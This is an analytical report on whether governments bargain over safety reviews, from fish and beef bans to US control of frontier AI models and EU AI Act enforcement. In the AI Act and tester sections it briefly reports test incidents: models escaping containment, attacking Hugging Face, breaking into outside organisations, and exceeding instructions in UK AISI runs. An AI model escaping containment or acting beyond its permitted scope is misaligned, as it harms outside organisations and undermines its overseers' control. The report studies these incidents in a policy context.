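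Norway's share of China's fresh salmon supply fell from around 90% in 2010 to below 30% by 2013. Those figures exaggerate the damage, because much Norwegian salmon still reached Chinese restaurants by other routes. Xianwen Chen and Roberto Garcia, in *Economic sanctions and trade diplomacy* (2016), traced it through Hong Kong and Vietnam, where imports from Norway rose to far more than people there were likely to eat. Traders paid more for transport and risk, and Norwegian farmers found other customers in a growing world market.

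Norway lost more exports to China than the salmon figures suggest. In *Too big to fault?* (2020), the economist Ivar Kolstad compared Norway with a combination of other countries whose exports to China had followed a similar path before the prize. He estimated that Norway lost between $780 million and $1.3 billion of exports from 2011 to 2013, which is a small amount for a rich oil exporter, though painful for particular companies.

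China never published a demand. The two governments restored relations in December 2016, after six years, with a joint statement in which Norway promised to respect China's "core interests" and said that it "will not support actions that undermine them". Salmon exports recovered after the two countries signed a health agreement in 2017. China had also cited a salmon virus when it tightened its restrictions in 2014 and 2015, and Norwegian farms do have that virus, so the agreement on testing had some technical content. But Norwegian fish had not become noticeably healthier, so the diplomatic statement is a much better explanation for the recovery.

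### Japanese seafood

In August 2023 the operator of the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant began releasing treated cooling water into the Pacific, and China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. China said the ban was meant to protect consumers from radioactive contamination. The International Atomic Energy Agency had judged that the plan was consistent with international standards and that its likely effect on people and the environment was negligible. China replied that this water, unlike normal discharge from a power station, had touched melted reactor fuel. Japan pointed out that some Chinese plants release more tritium, the radioactive hydrogen that treatment cannot remove, and that Chinese boats kept fishing in nearby waters.

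Japan's seafood exports to China fell from about ¥87 billion in 2022 to about ¥61 billion in 2023, although the ban covered only the last four months of 2023. They nearly disappeared in 2024. Scallops were the largest item. Chinese factories had been shelling Japanese scallops and sending many on to the United States, so Japanese exporters turned to factories in Vietnam and Thailand and sold more directly to the United States.

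Even if the science was weak, China's demands were related to the risk it described. It wanted Japan to end the discharge, or at least allow independent sampling. In September 2024 Japan accepted more international monitoring with Chinese participation. In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from most of Japan, and the first shipments left in early November.

On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law might allow a military response. China demanded a retraction. On 19 November Japanese officials confirmed that China had stopped seafood imports again. The official explanation was that the treated water needed more monitoring, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman added that, because of Takaichi's remarks, Japanese seafood would find no market in China anyway. The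 seafood, the water and the inspectors were the same as twelve days earlier, but China was now using a disputed safety measure to put pressure on Japan over Taiwan.

### Hormone-treated beef

Some governments do not give way. The European Union and its predecessor, for example, have refused since 1989 to import beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The ban is officially meant to protect consumers from a possible cancer risk. The United States and Canada, whose farmers use the hormones widely, regard them as safe and have always suspected that Europe wanted to protect its own farmers, who were producing too much beef in the 1980s. In 1995 the international food standards body, Codex, accepted the hormones, but the vote was 33 to 29, too close to show a scientific consensus.

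In 1998 the World Trade Organization ruled that the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef broke its rules because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European exports a year. In July 1999 Washington put 100% tariffs on Roquefort cheese, truffles, mustard and other foods. French farmers led by José Bové, who produced sheep's milk for Roquefort, took apart a half-built McDonald's in protest.

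The EU commissioned new studies instead of changing its law. In 2003 it concluded that one hormone, oestradiol, could cause cancer, banned it permanently and kept provisional bans on five others. American officials disputed the science, and a further WTO ruling in 2008 left the question open. The two sides settled in 2009 without resolving it. The EU agreed to let in more beef from untreated cattle duty-free, and the United States agreed to phase out its tariffs. A 2019 agreement reserved a growing share of the duty-free quota for American farmers, up to 35,000 tonnes a year, but the ban is still in force.

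Two things made it easier for Europe to resist. European ministers had written the ban into legislation, and voters liked it, so no single official could quietly waive it to please Washington. Arbitrators had also capped the retaliation at a small fraction of transatlantic trade, which made it bearable. An ally facing the loss of a frontier model would have no arbitrator to limit its losses. The settlement is still encouraging because it let the two governments bargain hard over market access without changing the safety decision. But Europe's firmness does not prove that the ban was scientifically sound, and it may have been a mistake that Europe defended for three decades.

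### The cases compared

In the table, the government that controls the review or restriction is the one whose conduct the three questions test.

| Case | Did it ask another government for something? | Was the demand unrelated to the stated risk? | Did clearance depend on compliance? | Did the technical finding change first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | Probably: Trump linked the case to a trade deal | Yes for trade; no for the penalties on ZTE | Unclear for trade; yes for the penalties | No, but ZTE accepted new supervision |
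| H20 licences, July 2025 | Yes: rare-earth magnets | Yes | Yes, by Lutnick's and Bessent's accounts | Bessent cited equivalent Chinese chips, but no new finding |
| H20 and H200 revenue shares | No: money from Nvidia | Yes | Yes | None published |
| Rule on affiliates, November 2025 | Yes: suspend rare-earth controls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threat to Canadian aircraft, January 2026 | Yes: approve Gulfstream jets | Yes | Yes, as a threat | No fault reported in the Canadian aircraft |
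| Norwegian salmon, 2011–2017 | Not openly | Yes, if the joint statement was the price | Probably | No clear change |
| Japanese seafood, 2023 | Yes: stop or monitor the discharge | No | Largely | No; Japan accepted more monitoring |
| Japanese seafood, November 2025 | Yes: retract remarks on Taiwan | Yes | Strongly implied | No |
| Hormone-treated beef | No: it required untreated beef | No | Yes | The EU added studies and kept the ban |

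Four rows have three yeses or something very close to that. American officials were responsible for three of them, all within eight months.

These cases prove that governments can trade safety and security decisions for concessions, and they show how, but they can't tell us how often it happens. They are famous because something went wrong, so a selection of famous cases will include a lot of bargaining. The Commerce Department decides tens of thousands of export licence applications a year, and aviation regulators regularly accept each other's certificates without presidential involvement. Nearly all of those decisions may be honest. Other trades could have gone unnoticed, so the true rate might be higher or lower than news coverage suggests.

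Executive discretion is the most consistent of the possible explanations for the trades. Ross could settle with ZTE, Lutnick could license the H20, and Chinese inspectors could hold a lorry of fish, all without a legislature's approval. Where the law gave officials less discretion, the threat was not carried out or the rule survived. The FAA never decertified a Canadian jet, and the EU never dropped its beef ban. American officials had at least as much discretion over frontier models in 2026 as they had over chips.

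Ross and Lutnick, the officials who ran the security controls in the American chip and telecoms cases, also took part in the trade talks. The aircraft case is different because the FAA does not negotiate tariffs. Trump could threaten to use its certificates but would have needed the agency to act. Model access looks more like the chip case, because Lutnick again has both roles.

Secrecy is less common in these cases than one might expect. China relied on it against Norway, and an unexplained delay at the port let Chinese officials deny that there was a sanction. American officials were more open. Trump posted his threat to Canada publicly, and Lutnick volunteered the remark about magnets. The administration likes to announce its bargains and has announced none over access to models, which is weak evidence that it has not made any in 2026. The evidence is weak because Bessent's denial of a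 quid pro quo over the H20 held up for about a month, and because a negotiator who would benefit if an ally's voters didn't notice a bargain would have more reason to keep it quiet.

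## Tariff threats against Europe's powers over AI models

In the Gulfstream dispute, President Trump used a tariff threat to hurry another country's safety regulator. He could do the same to the European Union, which has had legal powers over AI models since August. Most of those models come from American companies. The United States would then be using tariffs to win a lighter review of American models, rather than withholding a model to win a trade concession.

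### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, includes rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, through a department called the AI Office. The powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission can:

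- demand documents and information from a developer, and fine a developer that refuses;
- evaluate a model, if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying or if officials suspect a danger on the scale of the whole EU;
- require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market;
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

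These powers apply almost entirely after release. The Act gives little support to Stan's claim that the Commission can evaluate models before release, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still being used for research, development or prototyping. Before release, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass a set amount of computing, and they must assess and reduce the gravest risks. The Commission can ask to see that work later. But developers don't need permission to launch a model in Europe, so the EU has no equivalent of the American waiting list for Mythos 5.

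### The first cases

By 9 October the AI Office had sent its first information requests, to developers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, announced this to the Act's panel of scientific advisers. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Among other things, the office asked whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

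In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relayed.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

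The Commission's legal position is uncertain because both incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the drafters probably meant planned trials, not an agent escaping onto the internet. If the Commission goes ahead, its first big case under these rules will be against two American companies on disputed legal grounds, which would give the US government both a motive to object and a respectable argument.

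### The investigation Trump announced

Trump had already promised to retaliate against European fines. On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. The next day Trump announced a trade investigation into what he called the "robbing" of American companies. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and wrote that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). A group of 25 members of Congress had asked for such an investigation days earlier (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*).

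Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate whether a foreign government's policy burdens American commerce and is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. If USTR finds that the policy meets this test, it can put tariffs on that country's goods, including goods unrelated to the dispute.

France has already faced such a threat over its digital services tax. The US Trade Representative opened an investigation of the tax in July 2019 (White & Case, *US Trade Representative Initiates Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax*). It later announced tariffs on French goods but suspended them before collecting any, and France kept the tax.

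The AI Act does not appear to be part of the 2026 complaint. Trump objected to fines on Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and others, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the rules for AI models, which became enforceable nine days after the announcement. According to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the lawmakers' letter concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, a law on illegal and harmful online content. But Trump's wording was broad enough to cover any European fine on an American technology company, including OpenAI.

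It is unclear whether USTR formally opened the case. Trump wrote that his post should serve as notice of an immediate investigation, but the law requires USTR to publish a notice and ask the other government for consultations. The EU faces a separate Section 301 case, on excess manufacturing capacity. In November USTR (2026) ruled against 14 economies in that case, and Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reported that comments on the proposed tariff were due by 5 January 2027. That case does not concern digital rules, but a negotiator could still offer to soften the tariff if the EU treated Google more leniently.

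Washington has made a similar offer over steel. Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner, quoted an October Politico report that the United States had again warned the EU that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly proposed the same exchange in Brussels in November 2025, and Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called it blackmail.

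Tariffs seem to be this administration's preferred way to press Europe over digital policy. On 15 June, three days after Lutnick cut foreigners off from Fable 5, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine to press France to repeal its digital tax, as 冯 (2026) reported in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If officials had seen access to models as a bargaining tool, this would have been an obvious time to use it. One case doesn't prove much, though, since Trump had threatened wine tariffs before and may simply have repeated a familiar threat.

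### Do the rules single out American companies?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, has made the American case. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) counted 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the computing threshold for the strictest rules. Seven are American and one is European. American chatbots also receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, so American companies will bear most of the burden whatever the Commission intends.

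Nagrath also objected that the Act sets fines by a company's total worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, of which AI was expected to bring in about $13 billion. The Act caps fines for general-purpose models at 3% of turnover, so Microsoft could be fined up to about $8.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of its expected AI revenue. The Act's highest ceiling, 7%, would allow a fine of nearly $20 billion, more than that AI revenue, but it applies to banned practices such as social scoring. The objection is much weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little except AI.

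A rule can fall mainly on foreign companies without discriminating against them. If most cars on European roads were American, European brake standards would mostly burden American carmakers. The AI Act's threshold is an amount of computing, and it applies equally to French models. Protectionism is also an unlikely motive for this part of the law. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules off these models because they feared for their own start-ups, including Mistral. They would have had little reason to resist the rules if they had expected them to hurt mainly American companies.

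The Commission could still enforce the rules in a discriminatory way, even if their text is neutral. If it pursued every incident at American companies and ignored a similar one at Mistral, Washington would have a strong case. The Commission has hardly begun to enforce these rules, so there is no pattern to judge yet.

The Commission's spokesperson Regnier told Axios in July that EU legislation "is not up for negotiation". This is hard to fault in principle, since American officials would not let Brussels edit a law of Congress. But it doesn't address a complaint that a law is unfair, and the EU does discuss digital regulation with Washington. In April the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides were holding talks on the Digital Markets Act "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*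 (2026).

### Who is coercing whom?

The Commission's use of the AI Act does not meet the definition of economic coercion. The Commission makes demands of developers, not the US government, and developers can comply without any change in American policy. The demands also address the danger under review, since test agents that are properly contained are less likely to hack outsiders. A company that refuses can lose its European market, as it can under any product rule.

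The Commission has a conflict of interest. It has been preparing a case against Anthropic, and in the summer it was also asking the company for access to Mythos. If the Commission closed its case soon after Anthropic supplied the model, people would reasonably suspect a trade. Such a trade would be an abuse of the review, though it would be pressure on a company rather than economic coercion.

The American warning about steel is much closer to coercion. It concerns trade and is meant to change how the EU applies one of its own laws, which the EU is entitled to decide for itself. American officials could call lower tariffs an offer, because the EU would lose nothing it now has by refusing. But that argument treats the steel tariffs as normal, which few Europeans would accept. Trump's July post is harder to present as an offer, because a new tariff would leave the EU worse off. But Trump predicted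 both the tariff and the reversal of the fines without saying that reversing the fines would prevent the tariff, so he may have been announcing a punishment rather than making a demand.

If the Commission accepted the steel offer, its enforcement would become a bargaining chip. The Commission would have a reason to open cases against American companies to trade them away later.

### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument would work

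The EU wrote a procedure for such threats into its Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023:

1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where national governments vote, to make a formal finding. The Council normally has eight weeks. It needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries with 65% of the EU's population.
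3. The EU asks the other country to stop, and tries to settle the matter through talks, mediation or an international tribunal.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose countermeasures once a committee of national officials has voted on them. These can include tariffs and limits on services, investment or access to public contracts, in proportion to the harm.

Suppose Trump put a tariff on European cars and announced that it would stay until the Commission dropped its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could easily show what the tariff was for, because Trump would have said so. It would be harder to win the member states' vote on a finding of coercion. Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and one smaller country have a large enough combined population to block it, and German carmakers would want a quick settlement.

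Countermeasures would be awkward too. American digital services are the obvious target because the United States sells Europe so many of them, but European banks and hospitals depend on them. Limiting American AI would do to those banks and hospitals what Lutnick's order did in June. Washington could also retaliate against European services. USTR named Mistral among the companies at risk when it threatened such restrictions over European digital rules, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

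The instrument would be even less effective against a hidden demand over model access. If American officials quietly kept a model from European companies while asking for a change in the law, the Commission would first have to prove that the two were linked. The instrument's first two steps alone could take six months, and by then an open-weight model of similar ability might be free to download.

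In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed an American takeover of Greenland. The threat prompted the strongest calls for the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which it had never used. President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted to use it, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. The EU is unlikely to get a much clearer case than a threat to take territory from a member state's kingdom, yet its governments hesitated. They depend on the United States for defence and for help to Ukraine, and many preferred a tolerable trade deal to a fight they might lose.

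The Commission has mostly relied on the Turnberry deal to deal with American pressure over tariffs and digital rules. The European Parliament approved the agreement in June by 440 votes to 151. Stan (2026) noted in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that it left open whether the EU's digital laws would survive that pressure. When USTR proposed its new tariff in November, the Commission told Washington to respect the agreed ceiling of 15%, according to Gaveas (2026) in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*. Parliament had also secured clauses to protect the EU if the United States broke its commitments, and using them would be less dramatic than a formal finding of coercion against an ally.

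### Has the Commission gone easy on American companies?

Regnier's promise covered legislation, but the October warning was about enforcement. The Commission could leave its laws unchanged and still give way by opening a case late, asking for less or setting a small fine. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

So far, the timing of the Commission's AI enforcement suggests that it isn't giving in to US pressure. The powers took effect on schedule, nine days after Trump's threat. The AI Office then moved from voluntary documents to formal requests. Virkkunen announced in a speech on 14 October that enforcement had started, in the same week that the Commission reportedly passed the steel warning on to national governments. If the Commission had been anxious to please Washington, it probably wouldn't have made that announcement that week.

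The Google fine is more ambiguous. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and €890 million is well under 1% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company. The Commission may have set a lower fine to avoid a tariff, or it may have thought the amount fitted the offence. It announced the fine while trade relations were already tense, so it was at least willing to risk a dispute.

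Evidence of softening is stronger for the AI Act's other rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by up to 16 months. American officials had criticised the Act since early that year, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also publicly asked for a pause, and the technical standards were late. The proposal also kept the enforcement date for the rules on general-purpose models, the rules that matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic.

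When European companies and American officials want the same change to an EU law, it is hard to tell which of them brought it about. The EU's laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains are another example. The EU had already narrowed them under pressure from business when the United States asked for further changes in August, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Washington based its demand on an EU pledge that the laws would not hamper transatlantic trade, according to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026).

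The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test, because no large European industry is asking the Commission to drop them. A delay until January would mean little by itself, since officials are still reading the companies' replies and the research exemption is a real legal problem. It would be more suspicious if the Commission shelved the cases without explaining its view of that exemption and the United States then soon eased its steel tariffs or its proposed 15% tariff.

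## How suspicion of bargaining affects trust in a review

American reviewers of frontier models face the same suspicion of bargaining as the European Commission, and the suspicion does more harm in their case because other governments use their decisions as information. A government that has not tested a model can still learn something from American officials' decision to block or clear it, but how much it learns depends on why it thinks they made that decision.

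### What outsiders can learn from a verdict

Suppose 1,000 models come up for review and 200 of them are dangerous. An honest reviewer blocks 90% of the dangerous models (180) and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones (80). The chance that a blocked model is dangerous is therefore 180 out of 260, or 69%. Of the 740 models the reviewer clears, 20 are dangerous, or 2.7%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

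Now suppose the reviewer's government wants something to bargain with, so it also blocks 30% of the models that an honest reviewer would have cleared. It picks them without regard to danger, which adds 216 safe models and 6 dangerous ones to those already blocked. Only 186 of the 482 blocked models, or 39%, are then dangerous.

A government could also clear models that an honest review would block, in return for concessions. If it did this for 30% of them, 54 more dangerous models and 24 more safe ones would get through. Of the 818 models cleared in total, 74 would be dangerous, or 9%.

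| Reviewer's conduct | Models blocked | Chance that a blocked model is dangerous | Models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 260 | 69% | 740 | 2.7% |
| Withholds 30% of clearances to bargain | 482 | 39% | 518 | 2.7% |
| Trades away 30% of blocks | 182 | 69% | 818 | 9.0% |

Withholding safe models makes blocks less informative but does not make clearances less reliable. An ally that suspected Washington of holding models back to win trade concessions could still sensibly use the ones it cleared. But the ally might ignore a real warning. If American officials block a model because it can break into power stations, and ministers in another country take this for a move in tariff talks, they may not check their own power stations.

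Trading away blocks on models endangers users directly, because it makes a cleared model more than three times as likely to be dangerous. The closest precedent is the H20 chip, which American officials restricted on security grounds and then released as part of a deal over magnets.

An honest reviewer can lose credibility if an ally merely suspects it of bargaining. Suppose the ally thinks there is an even chance that the reviewer is withholding clearances to bargain. The ally can account for both possibilities by pooling the first two rows of the table, which gives 366 dangerous models out of 742 blocked, or 49%. The ally then has much less reason to believe that a blocked model is dangerous than if it trusted the reviewer.

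### Why secrecy makes suspicion enough

The ally could settle its doubts by looking at the test results. If it saw that the model had written working attack code, it would have little reason to care what else the reviewer's government wanted at the time. Without the results or the criteria, it has to guess at that government's motives.

Outsiders can check very little of the American process. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility, because nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the standards and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Stan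 (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that more than 25 organisations from left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. They were mostly worried about smaller developers, who had not seen the rules their larger competitors had seen. Allied governments are in much the same position as the smaller developers.

In June, officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, and his office asked developers in September to keep new models from UK AISI. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described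 the June instruction as intensifying a dispute in Washington over who should assess frontier models. CAISI kept testing and later published findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the pause was either short or incomplete. But those findings don't help an ally judge why Washington is holding back an American model.

Publishing some results could help attackers, which is a reason to keep them from the public but not from British or Japanese testers with security clearances. Sharing them privately with those testers would ease most of an ally's suspicions at little risk.

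### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have already had to decide what to do when they stop trusting the leading reviewer. Patrick Ky, then director of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told the European Parliament that before 2019 EASA was gradually doing less of its own checking on aircraft that the American regulator, the FAA, had approved (Aviation Today, 2021).

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents a software function called MCAS, which took its data from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. China grounded the jet the day after the second crash, and EASA did so a day later. The FAA followed on 13 March, after 51 other regulators had acted. BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won’t Fly Until Its Design Review Complete*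 noted that EASA had broken with convention by acting before the FAA.

EASA then refused to let the FAA decide when the repaired jet was safe. It wrote to the FAA on 1 April that there would be "no delegation", according to BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety*. EASA would review the design itself and not let the MAX fly until it understood both crashes and was satisfied with the pilots' training. AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reports that the review covered safety-critical systems that a transatlantic agreement had left to the FAA. Ky expected other authorities to want "a second opinion" too, and said "it was not like this a year ago".

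The FAA set up a panel to review its certification of the 737 Max and invited regulators from Europe, Canada, China, Brazil and Australia, among others. In October 2019 the panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the plane's MCAS flight control system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The FAA had let Boeing employees do some of the certification work, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that these employees had faced "undue pressures". The FAA itself had been too little involved to assess MCAS properly.

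EASA's own review took around 20 experts about 20 months (EASA, 2020). Ky said they had "started from scratch". They examined the whole flight control system, not only MCAS, and their study of the wiring led to a further mandatory change. EASA required the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA did. The main differences were that EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning and temporarily barred the use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

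The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Because the regulators had worked in parallel, Europe followed only about two months later, in January. Later aircraft faced longer delays because Ky announced that EASA would examine American projects in general more closely. AirInsight estimates that this added months, and sometimes years, to several Boeing programmes. EASA said in February 2021 that it would examine the new 777X more deeply, and Aviation Week's *EASA-Boeing Compromise Is A Positive Move For 777X* reports that the two sides took almost two years to settle their disagreement.

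Seven years after the crashes, trust has only partly recovered. In June 2026 Shepardson reported in *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes* that senior officials from both agencies said relations were much better. EASA was still reviewing the documents for the two new MAX versions itself, but the FAA expected EASA to approve them at the same time as the FAA or soon after. The agencies were also working on an agreement to share data. The next day the FAA (2026) published a joint pledge to exchange more safety information and have the agencies' leaders meet regularly.

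The FAA has restored its own trust in Boeing in similar steps. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new jets, with the FAA and Boeing alternating weeks. In July 2026, after eight months of data on production quality, it let Boeing issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). In both relationships, trust returned as one side regularly saw the other's work, but the American framework for AI models gives allies no comparable access.

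The MAX case is much better evidence of what regulators do after they lose trust in another regulator than of what makes them lose it. They lost trust in the FAA only after 346 deaths and a damning report. The FAA's fault was relying too much on Boeing, and nobody thought it had cleared the MAX to win a trade concession.

A closer parallel is President Trump's threat in January 2026 to "decertify" Canadian aircraft. EASA and the FAA made their pledge less than five months later. European engineers could see that the threat came from the White House and that the FAA had not carried it out. Allied testers might likewise keep trusting CAISI's technical work while doubting Lutnick's decisions about access, provided they can see the work separately from those decisions.

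EASA also had advantages that AI testers lack. Boeing could not sell the MAX to European airlines without EASA's approval, so it met the agency's experts two or three times a week and answered their questions. An airliner also stays in production for decades, while a model may be out of date in a few months. A 20-month review of Mythos 5 would end long after most customers had switched to newer models.

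### Does candour about dangerous abilities bring restrictions?

Reviewers depend on developers to tell them what a model can do, particularly when they have only a few weeks to test it. If a developer thinks a frank account will prevent the model's release, it has a reason to say less, or to avoid running tests whose results it would have to report.

The Commerce Department gave developers some cause for concern in June, when it cut off the successor to Mythos. Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that American developers had learned that officials could suspend their flagship products with little warning.

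According to Fox Business, however, officials blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to warnings, not its candour. If that is right, the lesson for developers is to respond to warnings faster, not to disclose less. OpenAI's experience in September also suggests that candour need not prevent a release. The company classified its Astra model's cybersecurity capability as "critical" and still released it, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

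Anthropic does not seem to have become more secretive about its models' misbehaviour, since it has continued to look for more cases. It found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. Later, while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, it discovered that it had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

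One company's conduct is weak evidence, though, especially as Anthropic has built much of its reputation on warning about AI. Outsiders also can't know how many findings developers have kept private. Disclosure did lead to questions and planned investigations by the European Commission. A regulator should respond that way, but the next developer to find an escaped agent in its records may spend longer consulting its lawyers before it tells the public.

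Government pressure caused the clearest change in what a developer disclosed. In early September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which Jones says was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Nothing suggests that Anthropic feared what British testers would find.

### What British testers lost, and what they add

In the same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra. Britain therefore had its own results for one of the two leading American models and none for the other. That test also seems to conflict with the White House official's claim that the policy applied to "every new frontier model", unless American testers had already finished testing Astra.

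The loss was temporary, because Washington reversed its request in October. The November documentation for Mythos 5.2 included a section on UK AISI's tests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Britain would have lost less if Washington had shared its own Mythos 5.1 results in the meantime, but no account of the episode mentions such an offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, concluded that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. It has no legal power to make developers share their models, and would need new legislation to get it.

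The United States would also lose something if the institute permanently lost its access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Its work on Mythos 5 shows how a second group of testers can find problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, the model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI publicly reported the behaviour on 4 August, and Anthropic then did its own investigation. American testers had examined the model's safeguards in June, but CAISI's public reports are on hold, so outsiders can't tell whether those testers had seen similar behaviour.

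The same incident shows a risk of having more testers. UK AISI had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was then its normal practice in such tests. The model was also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. Each additional institute that tests dangerous models this way adds another place from which a model could escape. This supports common rules on containment, and perhaps having a few well-equipped testers instead of thirty poorly equipped ones.

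### A network with uneven access

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to UK AISI, often with British help. Governments agreed in Seoul in 2024 to link such institutes in an international network. Several of the institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests, as do testers in the United States. A Japanese team that doubts a British result can rerun the test fairly easily if it has access to the model. Sharing software does not provide that access, and an institute without early access has to wait for the public release.

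Germany's new institute could end up in that position. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government decided on 8 June to found it and that its scope was still unsettled in August. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists its tasks as assessing AI risks, examining laws for use in a crisis and encouraging exchange with other states. The institute started in Berlin at the end of August, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), although three other cities still hoped to become its permanent home.

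The decision on the German institute came four days before Lutnick's letter, so it was not a response to the American cutoff. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, links the wider interest in the institute to a public debate about whether criminals could use Mythos against German banks. The Germans were worried about the model, not about American reviewers. The government had not yet decided what would happen when the institute's researchers found a serious risk, which Wählisch thought mattered much more than the choice of city.

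### Repeating a test is not rejecting a verdict

In 2019, EASA repeated the FAA's work and refused to accept the FAA's conclusion until it had finished. Allied governments have so far done only the first with AI models. No ally is known to have barred a frontier model because it thought an American clearance was wrong, or to have declared a model safe when Washington had blocked it.

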